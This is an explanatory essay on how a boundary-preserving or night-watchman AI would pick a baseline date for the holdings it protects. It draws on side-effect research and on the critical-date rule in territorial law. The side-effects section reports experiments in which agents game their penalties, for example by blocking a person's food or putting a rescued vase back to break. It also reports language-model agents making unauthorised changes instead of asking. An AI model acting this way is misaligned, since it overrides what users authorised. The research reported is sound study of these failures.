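# Choosing the Baseline Date for Boundaries an AI Protects, and the Rush to Grab Before a Freeze

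## Why an AI that protects boundaries needs a baseline date

A boundary-preserving AI is one whose main duty is to stop anyone from violating the boundaries of persons, groups or states. Several writers on AI safety have proposed building one, usually as a more modest alternative to an AI that pursues a complete theory of what is good. The boundaries start with the human body and, in many versions, extend to land, infrastructure and national territory.

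A *holding* is anything a person, firm, community or state controls and claims as its own, such as land, resources or compute (computing power). Holdings change hands all the time, sometimes by force, so an AI that protects them needs a *baseline date*. It protects borders and holdings as they stood on that date. The *freeze* is when the AI starts protecting those holdings and barring further taking. The baseline date and the freeze can fall on different days. For example, governments could announce in June that from July an AI will defend the borders of the previous January.

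### Boundaries as a minimal morality

The word *boundary* has a somewhat technical meaning here, taken from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2022 Critch began a series of essays arguing that game theory and utility theory were missing the concept. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces a short definition from 2023, "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. Roughly, what goes on inside affects the outside mainly through the boundary, and vice versa. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network firewall and a national border.

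One attraction of boundaries is that an AI could respect them without working out what anyone prefers. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* gives the example of a bacterium, which an AI would respect by leaving its membrane intact.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, made boundaries part of a safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture. His *AI Neorealism* (2022) centers on how to get through the period of acute danger from AI ethically, without creating something worse. He thought the question of how to build an AI "aligned with human values, including all that is good and beautiful" could probably wait. He conjectured that there is a set of features, understandable to humans and each scored at zero or below, and that keeping them all near zero would make human survival very likely. Boundary violations were his main candidate for those features. *What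 does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) describes an AI that would follow rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation. Its role is deliberately limited, so it would stop deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which happens inside the boundary.

Davidad's name for one such AI was the night-watchman singleton. A singleton is a single agent with nobody above it. The night watchman comes from political theory, where Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. In 2022 davidad sketched a utility function for the AI version, which one can write as

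U = min over all citizens *i* of min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen *i*'s boundaries, and becomes more negative the worse the violation is. The term *r*ᵢ is zero if the citizen has at least a baseline level of access to natural resources, and negative otherwise. Davidad described this in words, so adding the two terms instead of taking the worse one would also be a fair reading. The best possible score is zero, so the AI gains nothing by making safe people rich. Because only the worst case counts, a benefit to a million people can't make up for a severe violation of one person's boundaries.

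"Baseline access" in this formula means a minimum level of access, and the formula doesn't include a date. It may not need one if a citizen's boundaries cover only their body. But suppose they also cover land, and a neighbour seized a family's meadow in 2020. With a 2019 baseline, the family's score stays negative until it gets the meadow back. With a 2021 baseline, the family's score is zero, and the neighbour's turns negative if the family takes the meadow back. The baseline date therefore determines whether returning the meadow by force repairs a violation or commits one.

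Davidad has since left the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explains that the Open Agency Architecture relied on worldwide coordination to keep all use of AI safe, which he no longer thinks is achievable. He now hopes that a coalition of aligned AIs will defend against rogue ones. If that coalition defends territory or property, it will still have to determine whose it is.

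Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) independently proposes a superintelligence that keeps the peace between states. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of dangerous rivals, and leave individual murders to national police. Neyman concedes that getting China to agree might require an explicit exception for Taiwan. One reader asked what the watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. Whether that counts as ordinary policing or an incursion depends on which map of borders the watchman uses, so it needs a map before it can keep the peace.

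### Why a body is easier than a field

For most purposes, a person's body needs no baseline date. In a comment on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad, the reader miyazono contrasts boundaries that have a single intuitive location, such as the body's, with those for which somebody has to choose among several candidates. Miyazono's examples of the second kind are property rights and the sovereignty of communities, which start from culture, local laws and customs "and therefore vary wildly".

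Bodies have hard cases too, such as when a fetus gets its own boundary, or how much alcohol one person can feed another before it counts as a violation. Davidad raises the case of surgery. A patient may well want a surgeon to cut through the skin to remove a tumour, and an overzealous protector would block the operation unless it could recognise consent. Consent matters at least as much for holdings, because people sell land, give it away and leave it to their children. So a freeze should record who holds what on the baseline date, then update that record as people voluntarily transfer their holdings.

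Critch's definition does not settle what those first entries should be. Critch warns that a boundary in this sense is more than an arbitrary constraint or social norm. A fence meets that standard because it separates two yards, but it separates them just as well if a neighbour moved it ten metres last winter. Taken literally, a test of causal separation will pick out whatever separation exists on the day of the test.

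Davidad's more precise account also favors the present. In his comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, an action pierces a boundary if it makes a model that respects the boundary predict worse, relative to a model that lets influences cross it freely. Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside would probably count, since people can normally walk out to nearby streets. But if the person is already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete creates no additional error, and so no additional violation. The measure therefore starts from a prior condition even when the boundary is a person's body, and that condition can be imprisonment.

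An AI that protected only people's bodies might avoid the problem, but it could leave them without food. Miyazono guesses that the obvious boundaries may be enough for preserving life. Another reader asked davidad whether destroying all of someone's food sources, without touching their body, would pierce their boundary. He answered "almost surely not", and therefore thinks a safety plan needs a handful of separate goals, such as clean water and sustenance. Guaranteeing such a minimum makes the choice of date matter less, because nobody should fall below it whichever date is chosen. But it doesn't settle who owns everything above the minimum, or protect a state whose neighbour quietly occupies an empty district.

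Miyazono suggests building systems that match the boundaries current law already protects. This would make deployment easier, and a hurried coalition might take this approach. It also means choosing today as the baseline date.

### Today, earlier or later

An invented case illustrates the drawbacks of each choice of baseline date. In 1960 an army drove the inhabitants out of a valley. Forty thousand people live there now, most of them born there, and the descendants of the expelled families live across the border.

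If the baseline date is today, the AI has to turn back the expelled families' descendants as invaders. It would protect the 1960 seizure far more effectively than the army that carried it out could. If the baseline date is in 1959, the AI has to remove forty thousand people or make them pay, although hardly any of them took anything, and work out which great-grandchild gets which house. The 1959 boundaries may also be the result of a seizure, if the expelled families' own ancestors arrived in 1870 behind a different army. In general, moving the date back undoes more seizures, disturbs more living people, and relies on worse records.

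A future date gives governments time to settle their disputes first, but it also gives them a reason to seize territory before the date arrives. Suppose the major powers announce that the AI will defend whatever borders exist two years from now. A state that takes a neighbouring valley within those two years gets to keep it. Normally a conqueror has to weigh the value of the land against the burden of garrisoning it and the chance of losing it again, and the freeze removes most of both. Even a state with no wish to expand might seize land if it expected its neighbour to do so first. A *pre-freeze rush* is taking or claiming that happens because people expect a freeze.

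A country could also build up a good opening position by treaty rather than by force. Neyman imagines England in 1700 signing a treaty that gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman would treat the claim as illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later people and had no idea how much they were giving up. One reader thought the worry unnecessary because later powers would ignore such a claim, much as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas between Spain and Portugal. That is a fair point about treaties that humans enforce, but an AI that had adopted the treaty as its baseline would prevent anyone from ignoring it.

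### Why a mistake could be permanent

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values or one distribution of power has become very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes lock-in more generally, as a drop in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. Before some moment the outcome is quite open, and after it only a much smaller set of outcomes remains likely. The distribution of land and resources could be locked in this way when the freeze starts.

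Finnveden and colleagues list reasons why most past arrangements did not last: rulers aged and died, foreigners intervened, subjects rebelled, and new technology or social change favoured other values. An institution run by AIs that can do any task a human can do might avoid all of these. It could store its rules with digital error correction and keep copies in many places. When a new kind of case came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it what the original rules require. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

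Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the initial allocation of resources matters far more than usual when territory is much easier to defend than to attack, because that allocation could last indefinitely. Sales and gifts would change it somewhat, but the final allocation would still depend heavily on the first one. The essay's main example is star systems, which may be naturally easy to defend. A boundary-preserving AI would deliberately give defenders the same advantage on Earth.

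Neyman is less worried about this because the watchman only keeps the peace, the big decisions come later, and a consensus of the major powers could amend its duties or retire it. That last safeguard looks weak for a baseline date. A state that gained a great deal from the date may be a major power partly because of that gain, and under a consensus rule it could veto any change. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought's 2026 essay on guarding space colonies, acknowledges that fixing such a system's rules in place is itself a lock-in event.

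Even if everyone did agree to renegotiate, the date would affect the result. Critch's interest in boundaries began with the role of fallbacks in bargaining. A party's fallback is the outcome it gets if talks fail, and it means little unless something protects it. In the mathematician John Nash's standard model, two parties divide something worth 100 to either of them, and each gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left over. If both fallbacks are 20, they split the total 50–50. If one party seizes 10 from the other just before the baseline date, the fallbacks become 30 and 10, and the split becomes 60–40. The party that seized 10 keeps the full gain, even though the negotiation itself is peaceful and voluntary.

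A reader of Neyman's proposal raised a related difficulty. War is the last resort when diplomacy fails today, so if war is banned, whatever replaces it becomes very important. On Earth, the reader thought, falling back on present property rights would probably be reasonable, but it is hard to specify a similar fallback for unclaimed resources, such as those in space.

### The decisions, in order

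Whoever sets up a boundary-preserving AI has six things to decide. The order matters, since the earlier answers limit the later ones.

1. What kind of baseline to use. A fixed baseline never moves, a rolling baseline moves forward so that newer holdings come under protection, and a retroactive baseline lies before the day of the announcement. (Researchers who penalise AI systems for side effects face a similar choice about what to compare the world with.)
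2. Which date to pick, when the parties disagree about when their dispute began and each prefers a moment at which it held more.
3. Which period's law to apply to old acquisitions. A conquest that was lawful in 1700 would be unlawful now.
4. Whether long possession can make good a holding that began wrongly, and if so, how many years it takes and whether protests by the previous holder stop the clock.
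5. How to announce the freeze: how much warning to give, whether to reveal the date beforehand, and what to do about anything people take in between.
6. Who may revise the baseline afterwards, and on what grounds. If revision is too hard, an early mistake stays. If it is too easy, nobody can rely on the protection, and the contest over holdings turns into a contest over the date.

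## Fixed, rolling or retroactive: choosing the kind of baseline

AI researchers have compared baselines formally in one setting: penalties that discourage an AI agent from causing side effects. A side effect is a change to the world that the agent's task doesn't call for, such as a vase that a robot breaks while carrying a box across a room. Nobody can list in advance everything the robot should leave alone, so the designer subtracts a general charge for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward at each step that amounts to

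reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world is from the baseline state, and β is a weight that the designer sets. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the detour is short, but still breaks eggs when somebody asks for an omelette.

The measure d has to grow with the damage. If it records only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing d. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *relative reachability*. For every possible state, they calculate how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, count improvements as zero, and average the results. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) use *attainable utility*. They take a set of goals, by default thirty randomly generated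 ones, and add up how much the agent's ability to achieve each one has changed in either direction.

Both teams tested their penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. These experiments are now dated as machine learning, but they isolate the effect of the baseline unusually well.

### Three baselines and how each one fails

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, meaning the world as it was when the agent arrived. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi would irreversibly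 change the starting state, so the agents had a reason to prevent it. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a different gridworld, where their starting-state agent went out of its way to block a pallet moving towards a person.

A second option is *inaction since the start*, the world as it would now be if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline fails when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another gridworld, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns it 50 points. In five of the eight variants that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and put the vase back on the belt to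 break. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Two variants avoided this because they did not penalize moves the agent could reverse, and one gave mixed results.

Turner and colleagues proposed *inaction since the last step* to fix this. The agent compares the result of its latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing for that step. It receives a penalty for each change only once, because the change then becomes part of the baseline. Their agent behaved well in all five of their gridworlds, whereas it failed in one when the baseline was inaction since the start and in two when it was the starting state.

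This baseline misses delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so there is nothing to penalise. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent paused, so the baseline already includes the breakage. Both teams patched this by simulating the future twice, once from the agent's action and once from a pause, and comparing the results.

The patch leaves a gap. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates it with an agent that goes out shopping. The agent opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline under which an agent cleans up after itself but doesn't undo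 what its task was meant to achieve, and they conclude that no existing baseline does this.

They also question whether doing nothing is a sensible baseline, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this problem, in which the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in a car that would crash if the agent did nothing.

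### Work from 2025 and 2026

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that these penalties still apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline and tests it in a gridworld based on a Chinese story, in which a boy smashes a vat to save someone trapped inside. In one layout, an agent with no penalty smashed the vat because it was in the way, and so freed the trapped person 98.7% of the time. Adding the side-effect penalty, which discourages changes to the world even when someone in it needs help, cut the rescue rate to 0.3%. The rate returned to 99.8% only when the designers added a separate reward, based on the agent's estimate of how bad it would be if it were trapped in the vat.

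Newer work keeps the general formula but replaces inaction with other references. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer can specify that action in advance or take it from an existing policy. This would handle the motorway case if someone can supply a safe policy for driving on it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists the changes that are allowed. Its benchmark gives language-model agents 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a recorded initial state and a list of the changes the user's request authorises. A program replays the agent's changes on the initial state and flags any not on the list. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate rose to 38.8% when the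 request was ambiguous, for example when a user asked the agent to forward an email and two emails matched the description. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases.

A starting state plus a list of authorised changes is also the most natural design for a freeze, with a register of holdings as the starting state and voluntary transfers as the authorised changes. The benchmark suggests that deciding what belongs on the list will be the difficult part. Three people checked a sample of the changes and agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 where they reached a clear majority. They reached no majority on some others, even though the disputed changes were routine office work.

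### From gridworlds to borders

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about what is already in good order. These assumptions carry over to societies fairly directly. Using the starting state as the baseline makes sense if the world was in good order at the start. A baseline of inaction since the start makes sense if the world was on a good course then. A baseline of inaction since the last step assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to the agent, so the present state should be presumed to be in good order.

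A fixed baseline corresponds to the starting state. An AI that enforced the 2030 map exactly would stop a farmer from selling a field and a province from leaving by an agreed referendum, just as the gridworld agent stopped someone from eating dinner. The register of voluntary transfers solves this, but the AI must then judge which transfers are voluntary.

Inaction since the start would mean asking who would hold each piece of land if nobody had ever switched the AI on. Suppose the AI turns back an army at a mountain pass in 2031. Without the AI, the army would have taken the valley beyond, so handing over the valley would bring the world closer to the baseline. Nobody is likely to propose this outright, but a state could make the milder argument that it should be compensated because it would have won the valley by now. Working out who would have held what would also be hopeless. Lindner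 and colleagues observe that in a chaotic environment even a small action leads to a world fundamentally different from the one without it, and a few decades of history with a superintelligence would surely be such an environment.

A baseline of inaction since the last step resembles a rolling baseline with no delay. If a neighbour moves a fence one metre overnight and the AI misses it, the new line is the baseline by morning, and the neighbour can do it again the next night. A rolling baseline for land would therefore need a delay, so that a holding is protected only after, say, ten years.

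*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses *baseline* to mean a reference point for measuring an agent's impact, not a value for judging its performance. Governments could similarly accept the 2030 map as the one the AI defends without agreeing that it is just. That might make a treaty easier to sign, but it would do little for a family whose house is on the wrong side of the line.

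The analogy between side-effect penalties and boundary protection fails in two ways. First, a side-effect penalty covers only what the agent does, so the agent's best policy is to leave other people's changes alone, whereas an AI that protects boundaries has to stop some of them. Second, the AI must distinguish a person eating their own dinner from a person eating their neighbour's, which it could not have learned from any choice of baseline state in the gridworlds.

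The other difference matters more for choosing a date. In the gridworlds, nobody anticipates the baseline. The designer sets the starting state, and the person at the end of the belt doesn't pile up dishes because an agent will soon arrive and protect whatever is on each plate. Only the penalised agent exploits a baseline, by putting the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. An announced freeze gives everyone a chance to exploit the baseline before the AI has started.

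### Ash and Birch

In an invented example, a region has 100 plots of equal value. In 2000, two countries called Ash and Birch hold 30 plots each, and 40 are free. In 2010 Ash seizes 10 plots from Birch, which leaves Ash with 40 and Birch with 20. In 2025 the two governments announce that an AI will freeze holdings in 2030. Both start claiming the free plots, and by 2027 Ash has taken 25 and Birch the other 15. Ash now holds 65 plots and Birch 35.

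The table shows how many plots the AI would protect for each country under four rules. The 2025 baseline is the day before the announcement, so it is retroactive by one day. The last rule is a rolling baseline that protects anything a country has held for ten years.

| Rule | Ash | Birch | Protected for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 2030 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Baseline of 2025 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
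| Baseline of 2000 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Held for ten years, as of 2030 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Held for ten years, as of 2037 | 65 | 35 | 0 |

With the 2030 baseline, Ash keeps both the 10 plots it seized and the 25 it rushed to claim. Nobody has to move, and the AI can work from current maps. But the rule encourages countries to grab land after the announcement, because every plot they grab becomes protected.

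With the 2025 baseline, the AI doesn't protect plots claimed during the rush, so claiming them is wasted effort if both countries expect the AI to apply the rule. Ash still keeps the 10 plots from 2010, whereas the 2000 baseline would make it give those back as well.

The 2025 baseline already makes the rush worthless, so moving the date back to 2000 doesn't discourage it further and only changes who gets the 10 seized plots. The AI could therefore deal with the rush and the seized plots separately, using the 2025 baseline for everything except those 10 plots and leaving them to a court or a negotiation. This would also limit how much depends on the older records.

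In 2030, the ten-year rule gives the same result as the 2025 baseline. The seized plots qualify because Ash has held them for twenty years, but the rushed plots don't, because the countries took them between 2025 and 2027. Under a rolling baseline with a delay of L years, though, a plot taken in year *s* becomes protected in year *s* + L if the taker still holds it. The last of the rushed plots therefore qualify in 2037, and from then on the AI protects the same holdings as it would under the 2030 baseline. A delay of 25 years would only postpone this to 2052.

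A waiting period is a weak deterrent. Suppose a plot yields a steady income forever and Ash discounts future income at 5% a year. If Ash could earn nothing from the plot for the first ten years, the plot would lose 39% of its value, since 1/1.05¹⁰ is about 0.61. If Ash can farm it in the meantime, Ash loses only what it spends on guarding the land. A government that plans for future generations will discount less, so the delay will deter it less.

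The phrase "anything held for ten years" also leaves open what happens to the rushed plots between 2030 and 2037. If the AI ignores them, Ash and Birch have up to seven years to fight over 40 plots, and they can commit all their forces because everything else they own is safe. If the freeze bars all taking from 2030, nobody can dislodge the countries from the rushed plots, and the ten-year rule has the same effect as a 2030 baseline. The AI could avoid that result by clearing the plots. Otherwise, the rule would have to exclude possession begun after the announcement from the ten years, and the baseline would then no longer roll for the plots that matter most.

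### When a rolling baseline helps

If the AI enforces the freeze perfectly, every change after 2030 is voluntary and goes into the register. A fixed baseline then never becomes outdated, and a rolling baseline adds only amnesties for takings before the freeze.

A rolling baseline is useful because the AI can make mistakes. Suppose it overlooks a forged deed in 2040, and someone discovers the forgery in 2120. Three generations have lived in the house by then, and none of them did anything wrong. A fixed baseline would give the house to the descendants of the forger's victims, if anyone can identify them. A rolling baseline would leave it with the family living there. Many legal systems protect long possession for similar reasons. But a rolling baseline also helps a thief who can hide a theft for long enough, so it should probably lag further behind the present where takings are easy to conceal.

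A rolling baseline also has to be fair to honest buyers. If the ten years restarted with every sale, a family that bought a house in 2035 would have no protection until 2045. To avoid this, a buyer would need to inherit the seller's years.

These considerations suggest using a fixed date for whatever people took in expectation of the freeze and a rolling rule for errors discovered long afterwards. The two rules don't conflict as long as the rolling rule permanently excludes plots taken in the rush.

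### Who would defend a past date

A retroactive baseline works only if people believe the AI will apply it, and it is hard to convince them even when the date is well chosen. A past date also helps little if everyone could predict it. If Ash expects in 2023 that an announcement in 2025 will set the baseline at the day before the announcement, it will rush to grab in 2023. One way to make a past date work better is to keep it secret until the announcement.

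The 2025 baseline leaves 40 cleared plots that belong to nobody, and a freeze that bars further taking would keep them empty indefinitely. The baseline date doesn't determine who should get them, so the governments need another rule for that.

That rule affects whether the countries still use the 2025 baseline in 2030. If the cleared plots stay empty, Ash ends up with 40 plots under the 2025 baseline and 65 under the 2030 one, while Birch ends up with 20 and 35. Both countries do better by abandoning the 2025 baseline, and they probably will, since they set it themselves. If they agree in 2025 to divide any cleared plots equally, the 2025 baseline gives Ash 60 plots and Birch 40. Birch then has a reason to insist on the 2025 baseline, because it gets 5 more plots than it would under the 2030 one.

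## Fixing the date in a dispute: the critical date in territorial law

A court deciding who owns the ten plots Ash seized in 2010 would face a smaller version of the pre-freeze rush. Once a state expects judges to examine its record on disputed land, it has a reason to improve that record by planting flags, opening police posts and issuing fishing licences. International courts have dealt with this for about a century by picking a date and largely ignoring what the parties did after it.

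Two kinds of evidence matter in these cases. *Title* means the facts that give a legal right to territory, such as a treaty that hands over an island. *Effectivités* are acts by which a state displays its authority over a place, such as licensing hunters or running a local court. In a 1933 case about eastern Greenland, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice required effectivités to show both an intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of authority. Very little exercise of authority could be enough if hardly anyone lived in the territory and the other state had no better claim. Effectivités normally don't displace another state's good title, but they usually settle the case if neither state has one.

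The *critical date* is the date after which the parties' acts normally no longer improve their legal position. According to the International Court of Justice's *Territorial and Maritime Dispute* (2007), there is such a date because a state with a claim to argue could be acting purely to strengthen it.

### How a court applies the rule

The court first asks when the dispute *crystallised*, meaning when it became a definite disagreement about who owns the place. Distefano (2018), in *Time factor and territorial disputes*, collects the tests. One state's claim must meet positive opposition from the other, so a government that merely covets an island has no dispute over it yet. The British lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice listed six moments that could serve as the critical date:

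1. The dispute begins.
2. The plaintiff state makes its claim.
3. The disagreement hardens into a definite issue of sovereignty.
4. One side proposes a peaceful settlement.
5. A settlement procedure starts.
6. The case reaches an international court.

Decades can separate the first of these from the last.

The court then disregards what the parties did after the critical date, unless the acts are "a normal continuation of prior acts" and the state did not undertake them to improve its legal position. The French jurist Daniel Bardonnet, whom Distefano follows, splits this exception into three conditions. The state's relationship with the territory must be essentially the same before and after the date, the later acts must develop gradually out of the earlier ones, and their sole purpose must not be to strengthen the claim. Motives are hard to prove, so the outcome probably depends largely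 on the first two conditions, which a court can check against records.

Acts that fail these conditions can still serve as evidence of how things stood earlier. Suppose a dispute over an island crystallised in 1960. If a state opens a customs post there in 1975, the post does not strengthen its claim. But if its foreign minister writes a letter that year admitting that the island belonged to the neighbour in 1950, the court can consider the letter as evidence of who held the island before the dispute.

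### Minquiers and Ecrehos

Tribunals used critical dates before anyone had worked out a theory of them, as in the Island of Palmas award of 1928. Fitzmaurice supplied the theory in 1953 as counsel for Britain, in a case against France over the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets between Jersey and the French coast. He argued for a strict version, in which whoever had sovereignty on the critical date has it now, because "time is deemed to stop at that date".

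In *The "Critical Date" of the Takeshima Dispute*, Miyoshi (2015) recounts that each government proposed a date that suited it. France wanted 1839, when the two countries signed a convention on oyster fishing. That would have excluded more than a century of British acts on the islets. Britain wanted a date that would have excluded almost nothing, 29 December 1950, when the two countries agreed to take the case to the Court.

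The Court accepted neither date. The dispute in 1839 was about oyster fishing rather than sovereignty, which France first claimed over the Ecrehos in 1886 and over the Minquiers in 1888. But the Court didn't use those years as cutoffs either, because activity on the islets had developed gradually long before the dispute and had continued in much the same way since. It therefore also considered later acts, except any that a party took to improve its legal position. Britain won both groups, although the Court had not adopted the strict cutoff Fitzmaurice argued for.

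### Why Malaysia won Ligitan and Sipadan

The International Court of Justice gave the exception its present wording in *Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan* (2002), a case between Indonesia and Malaysia over two tiny islands off north-east Borneo. *Sovereignty Over Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan (Indonesia V Malaysia)* (2008) notes that nobody lives on Ligitan and that Malaysia turned Sipadan into a scuba-diving resort in the 1980s.

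Both countries first argued that they had inherited the islands under treaties. Indonesia relied on an 1891 convention between Britain and the Netherlands, which drew part of their border in Borneo along a line of latitude. Indonesia argued that the line continued out to sea and left both islands on the Dutch side. The Court found that it stopped at the east coast of Sebatik, an island close to Borneo. Malaysia claimed title through a chain of transfers from the Sultan of Sulu through Spain, the United States and Britain. The Court could not establish that the islands had ever belonged to the sultan, or that any later holder in the chain had acquired them by treaty.

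That left the Court with the effectivités. The two countries had made conflicting claims in 1969, during talks on dividing the continental shelf, so the Court looked primarily at acts before that year. It counted only acts that clearly concerned these two islands. A general regulation for the region counted only if its terms or effects showed that it applied to them.

Malaysia's evidence came mostly from North Borneo, which a British company ran until the territory became a colony in 1946. It became part of Malaysia in 1963. The table lists the main acts each side relied on.

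| Act | Relied on by | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|
| In 1921 the Dutch destroyer *Lynx* sent an armed boat to Sipadan and a seaplane over both islands | Indonesia | No. The ship was hunting pirates jointly with the British navy, and nothing showed that the Dutch navy thought the islands were Dutch |
| Indonesian fishermen traditionally used the waters around the islands | Indonesia | No. They acted privately, without government authority |
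| North Borneo regulated turtle catching and egg collecting from 1917 and still issued licences in 1954 | Malaysia | Yes. The 1917 rules named Sipadan and the 1954 licence named both islands |
| North Borneo officials settled disputes over turtle eggs on Sipadan | Malaysia | Yes |
| North Borneo made Sipadan a bird sanctuary in 1933 | Malaysia | Yes. The measure named the island |
| North Borneo built lighthouses on Sipadan in 1962 and Ligitan in 1963 | Malaysia | Yes. Lighthouses normally prove little, but they can matter on very small islands |

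The Court did not treat acts from before 1930 as those of a sovereign, because Britain did not yet claim sovereignty over islands so far from the coast. But the Court didn't ignore these acts, because Britain held that the company was entitled to administer the islands, and the United States, a possible rival owner, had formally accepted this in 1907.

Indonesia's own legislation also hurt its case. Its 1960 law marking the outer limits of its waters used neither island as a reference point. Indonesia explained that it had prepared the law in some haste before a United Nations conference.

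The diving resort was built too late to help Malaysia's claim. Indonesia said that the two governments had promised in September 1969 not to change the status quo, and that it had protested each time Malaysia broke that promise. Malaysia replied that tourists came once diving became popular, and that it had merely accepted a sovereign's responsibility for them and for the island's environment. The Court did not rely on the resort in its reasons.

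Malaysia won by sixteen votes to one. The Court called its acts modest in number but diverse, and thought they showed an intention to exercise state functions over a considerable time. A permit to collect turtle eggs helped Malaysia's claim more than a diving resort did. The Court also gave weight to Indonesia's silence. When the lighthouses were built in 1962 and 1963, Indonesia did not even send a reminder that it considered the land its own, which the Court found unusual.

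### When a dispute begins

In *Territorial and Maritime Dispute*, Nicaragua and Honduras disputed four small islands in the Caribbean and the boundary through the surrounding sea. Nicaragua wanted a single critical date of 1977, when the two governments exchanged letters about negotiating a boundary. For the sea boundary, Honduras wanted 1979, the year the Sandinistas took power in Nicaragua. For acts on the islands since independence, it wanted a date no earlier than 2001.

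The International Court of Justice held that two related disputes between Nicaragua and Honduras could have different critical dates. It rejected 1977 as a critical date because neither side had made a claim in that year's letters. The dispute over the sea began in March 1982, when Nicaraguan vessels captured Honduran fishing boats and Honduras protested. The dispute over the islands began only on 21 March 2001, when Nicaragua first reserved its rights to them in a written pleading in the case.

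Nicaragua's delay in claiming the islands therefore let Honduras rely on nineteen more years of acts there than the 1982 date would have allowed, even though one of the 1982 captures took place right beside them. The Court unanimously awarded Honduras all four islands, as Bekker and Stanic (2007) report.

The *Pedra Branca* judgment (2008), which awarded Singapore an island that Malaysia also claimed, repeats the 2007 explanation of the critical date and explains how a state can lose territory by staying silent. If another state acts as sovereign in a way that calls for a response, the owner's failure to react may amount to consent, and sovereignty may pass. The Court added that the facts must show this clearly and without doubt, because stable borders are so important.

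In *Nicaragua v. Colombia* (2012), the Court set the critical date at 12 June 1969, the day Nicaragua answered a diplomatic note that Colombia had sent on 4 June, as Distefano records. So a government can stop a rival from adding to the evidence for its claim by sending one clear letter.

### Gabon and Equatorial Guinea in 2025

Gabon and Equatorial Guinea both claim Mbanié and two smaller islets, none of which has ever had a permanent population. Gabonese forces occupied Mbanié in August 1972. Gabon said it acted merely for security reasons, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *A Commentary on the Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands*. Equatorial Guinea calls the occupation an invasion.

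In the case covered by the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 May 2025* (2025), the Court asked who held title to the disputed islets on 12 October 1968, when Equatorial Guinea became independent from Spain. Independence often supplies the critical date for former colonies, whose borders the law generally fixes as they stood that day. The Court held by thirteen votes to two that Equatorial Guinea had inherited Spain's title, since Spain had displayed authority over the islets continuously and without opposition.

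Gabon's long occupation made no difference to the result, but the case is weaker evidence than it looks because the Court never had to decide whether the occupation could have created a right. In the full judgment, the International Court of Justice (2025) records that Gabon based its claim to the islets on a convention that it said the two presidents had signed in 1974. Once the Court decided that this document was not a binding treaty, it had only Equatorial Guinea's claim left to examine.

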